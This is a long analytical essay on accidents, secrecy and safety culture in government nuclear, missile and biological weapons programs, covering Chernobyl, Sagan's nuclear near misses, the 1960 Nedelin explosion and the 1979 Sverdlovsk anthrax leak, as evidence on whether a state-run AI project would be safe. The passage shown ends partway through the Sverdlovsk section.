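# Accidents and safety culture in government weapons and biodefense laboratories, and what they imply for state-run AI

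## State weapons laboratories, safety culture and the question for AI

Since the 1940s governments have done much of the world's most dangerous research themselves. State laboratories developed nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and biological weapons. They also do much of the research meant to protect people against biological weapons, known as biodefense, which often requires handling the same pathogens. Several of these programs had grave accidents, and officials hid some of the accidents for years. At least one program ran very hazardous machinery for decades with few serious failures.

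That record now bears on AI policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a program to develop artificial general intelligence, like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, objected to the secrecy and military command and argued for a public, civilian-led program modeled on the Apollo moon landings. Either program would be a state AI project, in which a government develops the most capable AI systems or directly controls their development.

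Would a government be a safer builder of such systems than the private firms that build them now? One reason to doubt it is the claim that state programs are prone to accidents for reasons that come with being state programs. The claim has three parts:

- Secrecy hides hazards and blocks learning. Staff at one site never hear about the accident at another, and outsiders cannot check either of them.
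- Mission urgency overrides safety rules. Mission urgency is pressure from deadlines, rivals or superiors to finish a task that the state regards as vital.
- Public programs drift toward military use. Military drift is the movement of a publicly funded research program from civilian aims to military ones.

A case can support one part of the argument without being evidence for the others. Drift is a separate concern, since a change of purpose is not an accident. It matters for safety mainly because military work tends to bring secrecy and urgency. Private firms also keep secrets and race their rivals, so evidence that secrecy and hurry cause accidents is not by itself evidence that governments are worse.

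"State laboratory" covers several arrangements. The Soviet Ministry of Defense ran its own biological facilities, while other, nominally civilian institutes also worked for the military. The US Army runs biodefense laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also handles dangerous pathogens, is a civilian health agency. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, belongs to the US government, but a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. These arrangements differ in who can stop the work and whether that person also wants the output. Independent oversight here means review by a body that does not answer to the managers responsible for output and that can stop work or publish its findings.

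The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, sets the legal line between defensive and offensive biological research. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 185 states now belong to it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment outright, but it bans pathogens only in types or quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep dangerous agents for vaccine or detection work, and outsiders checking its compliance have to judge what the work is for, which is hard for them to do. The treaty's members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, according to the Nuclear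 Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the Soviet Union signed in 1972 as it was beginning a massive expansion of its offensive program.

### Safety culture and Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, the explosion of a Soviet power reactor in Ukraine that April. People began using the term before it had a clear definition. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted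 by their significance." More plainly, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger when safety conflicts with other goals.

INSAG expected every operator to say it already did all this, so the group listed things an inspector could look for, such as a written policy that puts safety above production and project schedules, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and a regulator with enough staff, money and freedom from interference.

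In 1986, INSAG had given prominence to the Soviet delegates' view that the operators at Chernobyl were almost entirely to blame. In a second report for the IAEA in 1992, it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the institutions around it. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had discovered this flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but he did not. The operators at Chernobyl also did not know the nature or causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, because the organizations that ran the plants did not exchange such information. The Soviet regulator was too weak to counter the pressure for production.

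Secrecy and hurry only partly explain the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet delegation did not disclose the control rod flaw at the 1986 review meeting, and INSAG wrote that its first account would have been different if the delegation had. But people in the industry knew about the Ignalina finding. They had been warned, and there was apparently a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Those conditions then occurred at Chernobyl in almost every detail. More openness would have helped with the Leningrad accident, but perhaps not at all with the rods. Chernobyl was also a civilian power station, so its staff were under pressure to produce electricity, not weapons.

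### Three theories of organizational accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes the theory before criticizing it. Perrow argued that small failures will eventually combine into an accident, whatever the operators do, in any technical system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly forces changes in others, leaving no time to intervene. Backup devices may make accidents more likely because they add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966,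 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

On Perrow's theory, a secret, hurried program has poor prospects of avoiding accidents, because hurry removes slack and secrecy leaves fewer people who understand how the parts interact. An open, patient program running the same machinery also has poor prospects, so if Perrow is right, the machinery matters much more than who owns the laboratory.

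Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered no remedy except redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the coupling. Podvig (2014), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, complains that people apply Perrow's terms to almost any complicated system, although he agrees that the terms fit nuclear arsenals. A cracked seal that exposes one worker to a pathogen is an ordinary equipment failure, and normal accident theory does little to explain it.

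Research on high-reliability organizations began by studying successes: organizations that ran hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts dates the field to the mid-1980s at Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and Karl Weick soon joined them. The group's examples included two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, so government-run organizations could be highly reliable. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that researchers believed such organizations share: leaders who put safety first and make that clear, independent backup channels, authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it, continuous training, and learning from near misses. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later advised organizations to take weak signals of trouble seriously and defer to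 expertise as well.

A secret program could in principle do all of these things. On this view, it would go wrong if secrecy kept bad news from the people able to act on it, or if people in practice put the deadline ahead of the leaders' stated priorities.

The findings may apply only partly to a weapons laboratory. Dulac and colleagues point out that the organizations in these studies had a good deal of slack. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, and aircraft carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, can cancel flying in bad weather. In war they often cannot, and safety then has to compete with the military objective. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in high-reliability organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. Research laboratories, by contrast, exist to study what is not yet known. The findings therefore probably apply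 better to operating a mature technology than to inventing one.

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking that has not yet caused harm. She developed it in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles had come home safely, and with each return the damage looked more acceptable. Figures in Dulac and colleagues suggest how far this can go. At any time the shuttle program had more than 3,000 waivers in force, out of more than 4,000 components in the most critical categories. Each waiver allowed flight with a problem not fully resolved. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank during launch for about two decades before a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Before that flight, managers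 had given staff screensavers counting down to a space station launch. Dulac and colleagues treat the waivers and the foam as signs of technical uncertainty that no program of this kind could have eliminated. That is fair, but a program with so many waivers in force will also struggle to notice which problems are dangerous.

Vaughan's account implies that a hurried program will bend its rules without consequence and then stop noticing that it is bending them. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping out people who are not used to the practice and might be shocked by it, but the problem can also arise without secrecy. NASA is a civilian agency that worked largely in public view, and Vaughan found that specialized units lose sight of one another's work even when nothing is classified.

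### Sagan's study of US nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set normal accident theory against high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the book's publisher, he used formerly classified archives to look for close calls in the US nuclear arsenal. He summarized the results in a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz. Sagan regarded the United States as a tough test for a pessimist because its military is highly professional and under strong civilian control. Problems found there would probably be worse elsewhere.

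During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then fired the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, and someone altered evidence during the later investigation to hide this from higher authorities. On October 28, the North American air defense command received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had put in a test tape. Officers discovered the error only after no explosion occurred in Tampa.

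The commands changed none of the relevant procedures afterwards, and they repeated risky operations in the alert of October 1973. Redundancy could itself be a hazard. The Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to establish whether a dead radar link meant a Soviet attack or a broken line. If that bomber had crashed and its weapons had gone off, the explosion would have seemed to confirm an attack. Civilian officials, not the commands, cancelled the airborne alert flights in 1968 after a series of bomber crashes.

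Sagan adds political causes to Perrow's engineering explanation of accidents. Leaders have good reason to blame a low-level operator after an accident, because doing so clears them and costs less than changing the system. Operators know this and keep quiet. A strong organizational culture, which high-reliability researchers recommend, can turn into concern for the organization's reputation and disdain for outsiders. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in covert weapons programs, because tight compartmentalization makes thorough safety monitoring unlikely and no public debate challenges military interests. His example of mission urgency is from China, where Marshal Nie Rongzhen decided in October 1966 to send a test missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across the country. Nie apparently knew the risks but went ahead because he believed the weapons program needed a public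 success in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

None of these episodes ended in an accidental nuclear explosion, and Sagan took that seriously. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the US military had done worse than people knew but better than they should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence. A believer in high-reliability organizations could read the same decades as a success, and the archives don't rule that out, because how alarming a near miss is depends on how close to disaster one thinks it came. The archives do establish that a professional military under civilian control failed to learn from safety violations and hid them from its own superiors.

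### Seven programs and the limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence on the three-part claim comes from seven programs. Three are Soviet: the missile program whose rocket exploded on its launch pad in 1960, the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in 1979, and Biopreparat, a biological weapons network with a civilian name. The other four are American: Los Alamos, the CDC laboratories that had accidents in 2014, the Army's biodefense laboratories, and the Navy's submarine and reactor programs. Together they cover open and secret work, civilian and military control, and two very different political systems.

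Most of these cases attract attention because something went badly wrong and somebody later wrote it up, so the sample is not random. The Navy's programs are included as a state effort with a strong safety record. Without such a case, readers could not tell the features of failed programs from those of state programs in general.

Even so, a handful of famous accidents cannot yield an accident rate. Dulac and colleagues insist that organizations should be compared by counting accidents against the amount of a given activity over a common period, and outsiders don't have those figures for secret laboratories. Accident statistics also suffer from reporting bias, since some organizations record or disclose more of their accidents than others. For the Soviet biological program, even the basic record is thin. The standard history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, relies heavily on interviews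 with about a dozen of the program's former scientists. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the official archives are closed and the most important sites remain inaccessible, and the two historians themselves warn of large gaps. If a Soviet institute learned from an accident and fixed the problem, outsiders might well not know.

No company has run a nuclear arsenal or a biological weapons program on its own account, so the cases leave open how a company would have handled the same task. They can still show whether and how secrecy, urgency and military control did harm in particular places. A single secret, urgent military program with a good safety record would also be enough to refute the strongest version of the claim, that these conditions make disaster inevitable.

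## The Nedelin rocket explosion, 1960

On the evening of October 24, 1960, the Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its pad at Baikonur, a secret test range in Kazakhstan, about half an hour before its first test launch. Roughly 250 people were near it, and around a hundred of them died. One was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces and was in charge of the test. He had wanted the missile to fly before November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Among the seven programs, this is the clearest case of mission urgency overriding safety rules.

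### The missile and the deadline

The Soviet Union already had an intercontinental missile, the R-7, which had launched Sputnik, but it was a poor weapon. Crews had to fuel it just before launch, which was slow and left it exposed to attack. James Oberg's *Disaster at the Cosmodrome* (1990) reports that the military deployed only four R-7s as weapons, while the United States was bringing its Atlas missiles into service. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* explains that the R-16 used propellants that could stay in the tanks for a few days, so crews could keep it ready during a crisis. But those propellants were corrosive and poisonous, and they caught fire on contact with each other.

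Sergei Korolev's design bureau developed the R-7, and a competing bureau under Mikhail Yangel developed the R-16. Soviet missile designers had a lot to gain from a success. Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other* (2014), a history of the Soviet moon rocket, describes how a nuclear missile test in 1956 gave Korolev enough standing to telephone the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, directly. Yangel had yet to prove himself in the same way. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction from memoirs and released documents, describes him as impatient to show Khrushchev what his bureau could do.

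The rivalry gave Yangel a reason to hurry, but the date seems to have come from Nedelin. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer, recalled in his memoir that the first launch had been planned for July 1961 and that work was ahead of schedule when Nedelin moved the launch up to November 7, 1960 (retold in *The Nedelin Disaster*, Smithsonian magazine, 2010). Yangel sent the first rocket to the range in September with many technical problems unsolved. A State Commission, a temporary body of senior officials from the organizations involved, then set the launch for October 23. Nedelin chaired the commission, which supervised the test. He was also the missile's future user and the superior of the officers who ran the range.

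### Two days on the pad

Crews fueled the rocket on October 23. The rules required everyone without an essential job to leave the pad before fueling, but Nedelin, Yangel, and about 150 others stayed. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, and the officer in charge of R-16 testing should have cleared the area. According to RussianSpaceWeb, neither felt able to enforce the rules in front of Nedelin, their boss.

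The rocket soon began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers called this acceptable and assigned men from a chemical unit to contain it. Technicians then sent a command to burst some seals in the pipes of the second stage, the upper part of the rocket, but faults in the control panel caused seals in the first stage to burst instead. After that, the rocket could stay fueled for no more than two days, which gave the crew a second, physical deadline. Minutes later, valves on one of the first-stage engines fired by themselves, and a device that distributed electric power failed.

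Gerchik later claimed that his team had proposed draining the rocket and taking it off the pad, and that the leadership refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance to do such things in a nuclear war. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also says that Nedelin rejected a suggestion from workers to drain the rocket before repairing it. Gerchik had an interest in telling the story this way, because clearing the pad had been his job. Draining was the safe choice, but the range had no procedure for it, the corrosive propellants would have left this rocket unfit for another attempt, and the launch would probably have missed the anniversary. Technicians began replacing the valves and the power distributor with the tanks full, and the managers moved the launch to the next day.

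On October 24 the State Commission gathered at a viewing stand 800 meters from the pad. When the launch team announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin demanded a ride to the pad to find out what was going on, and his subordinates followed him. Eyewitnesses recalled that the Kremlin had called him at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly. Gerchik ordered a chair for him, and Nedelin sat down 15 to 20 meters from the rocket. When people suggested that he leave, he reportedly asked what there was to be afraid of.

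The technicians were short of time and were running several tests at once. By one account they had to work without a diagram of the rocket's electrical system, because the engineer carrying it did not have permission to enter the pad. The dead included an officer from Korolev's R-7 program who had nothing to do with the R-16 and had come to the pad to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork.

The rocket's sequencer switched on the onboard systems in a set order. After a series of tests, somebody left it in its post-launch position. By the time staff in the command bunker noticed, the batteries in both stages were already on and the second-stage seals were open, so a single valve separated the propellants from the engine. A witness reportedly heard someone ask whether to turn the sequencer back to zero, and someone else say to go ahead. As the sequencer returned to zero, it sent the command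 that opened the valve. The second-stage engine lit and burned into the full first stage below it. Engineers had added that command as a backup in case the main system failed to start the engine in flight. The accident is therefore a fair example of Perrow's warning that redundancy can create new hazards.

The fire lasted two hours. A fence blocked people's escape, and fresh tar melted under their feet. Some jumped into pits around the pad and suffocated in the fumes. Yangel survived because he had left for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. According to Chertok, two of the colleagues who went with him hoped to talk him into another delay.

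### How many people died

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. On October 27 and 28, the range's acting commander signed an official list of 74 people killed on the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two dead soldiers outside the perimeter after the list was submitted, which brings RussianSpaceWeb's total to 92. Oberg reached a similar number from the memorial near the range, where in 1990 he read 54 names and noticed that Nedelin's was missing. His guide explained that Nedelin's body had gone home for burial and guessed that about 40 others had too.

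Other death tolls vary more widely. Russia's Ministry of Emergency Situations, in *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024), gives an official toll of 78 but adds that Chertok put it at 126. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. An old American press story in the CIA's declassified files reports that more than 300 scientists and technicians died, but it gives the wrong month for the explosion.

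Estimates of the death toll vary partly because some include only deaths on the pad and leave out the men who died in the hospital over the following months. The fire also burned many bodies beyond recognition. The official list stayed in a classified Communist Party archive until the 1990s, so for thirty years everyone else had to rely on memory and rumor. Even the most careful reconstruction, on RussianSpaceWeb, is inconsistent, with 74 military dead but 84 soldiers and officers in the mass grave. The figure of 92 is the best documented, but the true number could well be higher.

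### The Brezhnev commission

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, to investigate, and Brezhnev's group reached the pad the next morning. It included the first deputy minister of defense, the Party official responsible for the defense industry, and Konstantin Rudnev, who headed the state committee for defense technology. Rudnev's deputy, who had been a deputy chairman of the launch commission, was dying of burns. The group's members were capable and understood missiles, but they did not provide independent oversight because they were also the people who wanted the R-16.

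Their report was surprisingly frank. The investigators found that the test managers had been too confident in the safety of a complex rocket and had made decisions without thorough analysis. They identified the direct cause as a design flaw in the control system that allowed the second-stage valve to open during preparations on the ground. Earlier tests had not revealed the flaw. They added that the crew could have avoided the fire by returning the sequencer to zero before switching on the onboard power.

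Brezhnev told the staff that the commission did not intend to punish anyone, reportedly saying that "all guilty had been punished already." He seems to have meant the dead, but according to Smithsonian magazine, the authorities were lenient because they thought being at the scene was punishment enough for the survivors. The decision spared junior technicians the kind of scapegoating that Sagan expected after accidents, but it also meant that nobody senior had to answer publicly for keeping a crowd beside a fueled rocket.

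The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of steps before launch, and better safety measures. Although it had just blamed hasty decisions, it also recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming the tests in November 1960, which gave the program about a month to start again.

The R-16 first flew on February 2, 1961, and entered service that November. The first flight came five months before the original target of July 1961, even though the program had lost a launch pad and many of its experienced engineers. Nedelin had more time than his rush to launch suggested. Oberg repeats the space historian Curtis Peebles's claim that Khrushchev would not have needed to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 if the R-16 had succeeded sooner. Oberg calls this speculation, and a delay of about three months in the first flight seems too short to explain that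 decision.

It is hard to tell how well the range followed the new safety advice. Another fatal accident, involving a different missile, happened at Baikonur on October 24, 1963, and Russia no longer launches anything there on October 24. In 1980 an accident at Plesetsk, the rocket center north of Moscow, killed about 50 people.

### The plane crash story

On October 26, 1960, Soviet newspapers printed a short notice that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, with no mention of other victims. Officials advised the relatives of the dead to tell people the same story. Secrecy also hindered treatment of the injured. When the first survivors reached the local hospital, officials refused to tell the doctors what chemical had poisoned the patients, and gave way only after repeated demands.

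An Italian news agency contradicted the official story in December 1960, reporting a rocket explosion and naming three of the dead. American reconnaissance satellites photographed the damaged site within weeks, and by October 1965 the CIA had connected the explosion to the R-16, according to The Space Review. American officials also kept quiet, so independent researchers in the West had to guess what had happened. In 1981, Oberg published a theory that the rocket had been bound for Mars.

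The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reported that the first account in the official Soviet media appeared in the weekly magazine *Ogonyok* in April 1989. The *Ogonyok* account said that "a significant number" of people had died, and suggested that a technician had caused the explosion by plugging a cable into the wrong stage. That explanation was wrong if the commission's finding about the control system, made 28 years earlier, was correct.

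This kind of silence was normal for Soviet rocketry. Siddiqi describes how censors repeatedly blocked an article about the failed moon rocket until August 1989. At Baikonur, the secrecy mostly came after the explosion. It did little to cause the accident, except possibly in the case of the missing diagram. It is also unclear whether secrecy kept the lesson from the people who most needed it. Workers at the range knew the story from survivors and families, and the men who ran the missile industry had written the report.

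### How much the hurry explains

The control system would have had the same flaw on any schedule. This was the first R-16, its control system was new, and nobody had worked out how to drain the rocket. A more patient team would have had until July 1961 to find the flaw on a test stand, but might still have missed it, since some early rockets explode no matter what their builders do.

The number of deaths is easier to blame on the rush. If everyone except the technicians working on the rocket had been cleared from the pad, the same fault would still have destroyed the rocket and killed the technicians, but most of the 250 people would have been somewhere else. Inexperience was also a reason to be more careful. In his remark about nuclear war, Nedelin treated a leaking prototype as though it were a missile in service, to be launched on command. The managers accepted the leak and the crowd within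 hours, on a rocket that had never flown, so this was not quite normalization of deviance, which develops over many uneventful repetitions.

The deadline was so dangerous because the man who had set it also outranked everyone whose job was to enforce the rules. Plenty of other hurried projects keep visitors away from explosives. If Gerchik had been able to order a marshal off the pad, far fewer people would have died, even if the launch had been just as rushed. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) propose a similar explanation in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, arguing that the main cause was a systemic flaw in safety management, which they trace to cultural and political values. If those values were peculiarly Soviet, the explosion is weaker evidence about state programs in other countries.

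An American accident five years later helps test that. On August 9, 1965, contractors were strengthening a missile silo near Searcy, Arkansas, against nuclear attack. The Titan II missile inside had no warhead, but its tanks were full. A welder accidentally hit a hydraulic line with his welding rod, and the spray caught fire. Of the 55 men working in the silo, 53 died, nearly all from suffocation. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*, no other accident at a US nuclear weapons facility has killed as many people. The air conditioning then failed, and for some hours the silo was so hot that the missile might have exploded.

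Investigators blamed human error, poor ventilation, an elevator with no independent power supply, and the lack of other exits. They did not list a deadline among the causes. The government did not hide the accident. Within two days newspapers on the other side of the world carried the story, and NZPA-Reuter's *53 Die In Missile Silo Explosion* reported that President Johnson had ordered a full investigation. The Air Force suspended the same work at its other Titan II silos until the inquiry ended, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1965 — Aug 9, Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*. The silo went back on alert more than thirteen months after the fire.

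A military program can therefore kill dozens of people beside a fueled missile even when no marshal is rushing the work and the press is uncensored. Both programs made a simpler mistake by letting far too many people be near a fueled missile with no good way out. At Baikonur, an existing rule would have kept most of them away if followed. At Searcy, the men had to be there to do their jobs, and the silo's designers had not given them another exit.

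## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and drifted south over houses and factories. At least 66 people died. Most of the victims at Baikonur had died before any cover-up began, but at Sverdlovsk nobody fell ill for about two days, and many of those who died stayed healthy for a week or more. A warning from the laboratory could have saved lives, but the army gave none.

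Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it forms tough spores. People can catch it through a cut, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in the spores, which is the deadliest way. Doctors do not consider it contagious from person to person.

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, lies about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow and had 1.2 million people at the time. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army set up the laboratory in 1949 well outside the city limits. The city then grew around it, and in the 1960s the Ministry of Defense expanded the laboratory on the same site. People living nearby did not know its purpose, so they could not object.

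### The tainted meat story

The first victims fell ill on April 4 with fever, coughs and trouble breathing, and those who died usually did so about three days after symptoms began. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on April 11, nine days after the release. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the case list in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

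From April 12 the health authorities sent most patients with suspected anthrax to a single hospital with separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave preventive antibiotics to their households, and took samples of meat for testing. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. In mid-April clinics began offering a vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55 in the district where most patients lived. About 80 percent of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

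Officials told the public that the disease had come from infected meat. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat and sick animals, and the authorities confiscated and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. The posters named anthrax openly, but officials were hiding how it had reached the city.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital and public health records. Doctors were not allowed to write the diagnosis in official reports, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Biological Weapons Threat* (1999). Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who defected to the United States in 1992, adds in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to victims' families, and that several market vendors went to prison for selling bad meat. Alibek was not in Sverdlovsk during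 the outbreak and heard these details from people who were.

News of the outbreak reached the West through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, the newspaper reported a germ accident in October 1979 and, early the next year, reported an explosion with about a thousand deaths. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article titled "A Germ of Lying," which accused Washington of stirring up the arms race. That June, by Alibek's account, Tass said that hospitals had treated every patient successfully. Soviet physicians who came to the United States in 1988 to present the case reported 96 patients and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating infected meat.

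The meat story was persuasive because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution. Sheep and cattle south of the city also died of it in April 1979, after breathing in the same spores as the human victims.

### How the 1994 study traced the source

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, spent years asking Soviet officials to let him visit Sverdlovsk. He got there with a team in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the team returned in August 1993. The hospital records were gone, so the team had to work out who had fallen ill and where those people had been.

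The team's most useful document was a KGB list of the dead and their addresses. Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament, had written to President Boris Yeltsin to ask whether the government had caused the outbreak, because if it had, the victims' families were entitled to bigger pensions. She received the list and gave it to the team, Meselson recalled in the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, then led interviews with families about where the victims had worked and spent their days. The team also checked the list against gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Of the 68 people on the list, the team dropped three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. It added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths, and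 also found 11 survivors.

Meselson and colleagues knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients (coincidentally also the number of deaths). They mapped where each patient had probably been in the daytime during the week of April 2, which was at work for most and at home for pensioners and people on vacation. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell in a narrow zone about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the zone, so the team mapped them at home instead and counted 60. That choice slightly favored the hypothesis, but even 57 would have been striking. Three of the remaining six patients had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them through the zone.

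Investigators dated the release from the movements of five patients, military reservists who lived and worked well away from the area but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. Relatives and friends said that the classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, April 2, and that the men went home every evening. One family had a diary that confirmed this. If the men inhaled the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime and no earlier than April 2. The first patient fell ill on April 4, so the release must have happened within a period of about two days.

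Livestock died in six villages farther south along the same line. The farthest village, Abramovo, was 50 kilometers from Compound 19. The first two sheep there died on April 5. By April 10, seven sheep and a cow, all with different owners, had died or been slaughtered.

Finally, the team got the city airport's wind records, taken every three hours, from an American archive. Within the window, the wind blew along the line of cases only on April 2, from 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the airport's reports showed wind from that direction.

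Bad meat is a very poor explanation for this pattern. The reservists might have caught anthrax from food at a shared canteen, but that could not explain the cases among pensioners, factory workers and distant sheep, all along the path of the wind on a single day.

In 1992 the chairman of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical disarmament argued that if the spores had come from Compound 19, far more people should have fallen ill right beside it than farther away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud gets wider as it travels. By their calculation, the dose along the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 meters and 3 kilometers from the source, but the total dose across its whole width fell by a factor of only 4. A person farther away was therefore much less likely to get a dangerous dose, but many more people were in the cloud's path. The team also did not know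 exactly where people inside the two military compounds had been. They concluded only that the pattern of cases was "not inconsistent" with a source at Compound 19, which is enough to answer the objection.

The study team could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. They interviewed no one inside Compound 19, so the figure of five dead residents there depends on the KGB's list. A scientist at the laboratory told Alibek that 105 people had died in all, and nobody outside Russia can rule that out.

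### The missing filter

Meselson and colleagues did not claim to know what the laboratory had been doing that day or why the spores got out. The most common explanation, a missing air filter, is much less certain than the place and date of the leak.

In Alibek's version, a technician removed a clogged filter at the end of a shift and left a note about it, but the supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook. The next shift's manager read the logbook, saw nothing unusual and started the equipment. It ran for several hours before a worker noticed that the filter was missing. Alibek was working in Siberia at the time. In June 1979 he first heard about the accident from a visiting colonel, who had been drinking and would not give details. He says he got the rest from people who had been at the plant and from officers who had run the cleanup.

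Some of what he heard was wrong. He puts the accident on the night of Friday, March 30, before the reservists had arrived, and suggests that the KGB changed the dates in the medical records. Forged medical records would not explain a reservist's diary or the wind at the airport. He also writes that the whole night shift at a nearby ceramics factory fell ill and that nearly all of them were dead within a week. Meselson and colleagues found 18 patients who worked at the factory, which had about 1,500 daytime employees. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said the filter had been missing for an hour and a half at most, which is hard to reconcile with the several hours in his book.

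Three scientists published another version in Scientific American, based on interviews with people who had worked in the city or knew laboratory staff. In their account, the day crew took out two filters to check them on April 2 and later claimed to have told the operations center not to use that equipment. The night crew did not get the message. They noticed the problem at once but took three hours to shut everything down. This version has the right date, but the timing works only if the "night" shift started in the afternoon, before the wind changed. A third version appeared in the newspaper *Izvestiya* in November 1991, well before Alibek's book. In it, a retired general said the KGB had told him that somebody came in early in the morning and started work without turning on the safety filters. Statecraft's interviewer read this account to Meselson, who said he did not know whether the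 filter story was true.

All three versions attribute the leak to the filters, and a filter failure is a plausible way for spores to escape a sealed building. But the versions differ on who made the mistake, and they could all come from one rumor inside the program. If any of them is right, the direct cause was a bad handover or a skipped step, which could also happen in an open civilian laboratory. Mission urgency plays little part in these accounts. Alibek does describe three shifts working around the clock and a supervisor in a hurry to get home for the weekend, but the weekend detail doesn't fit a leak on April 2, which was a Monday.

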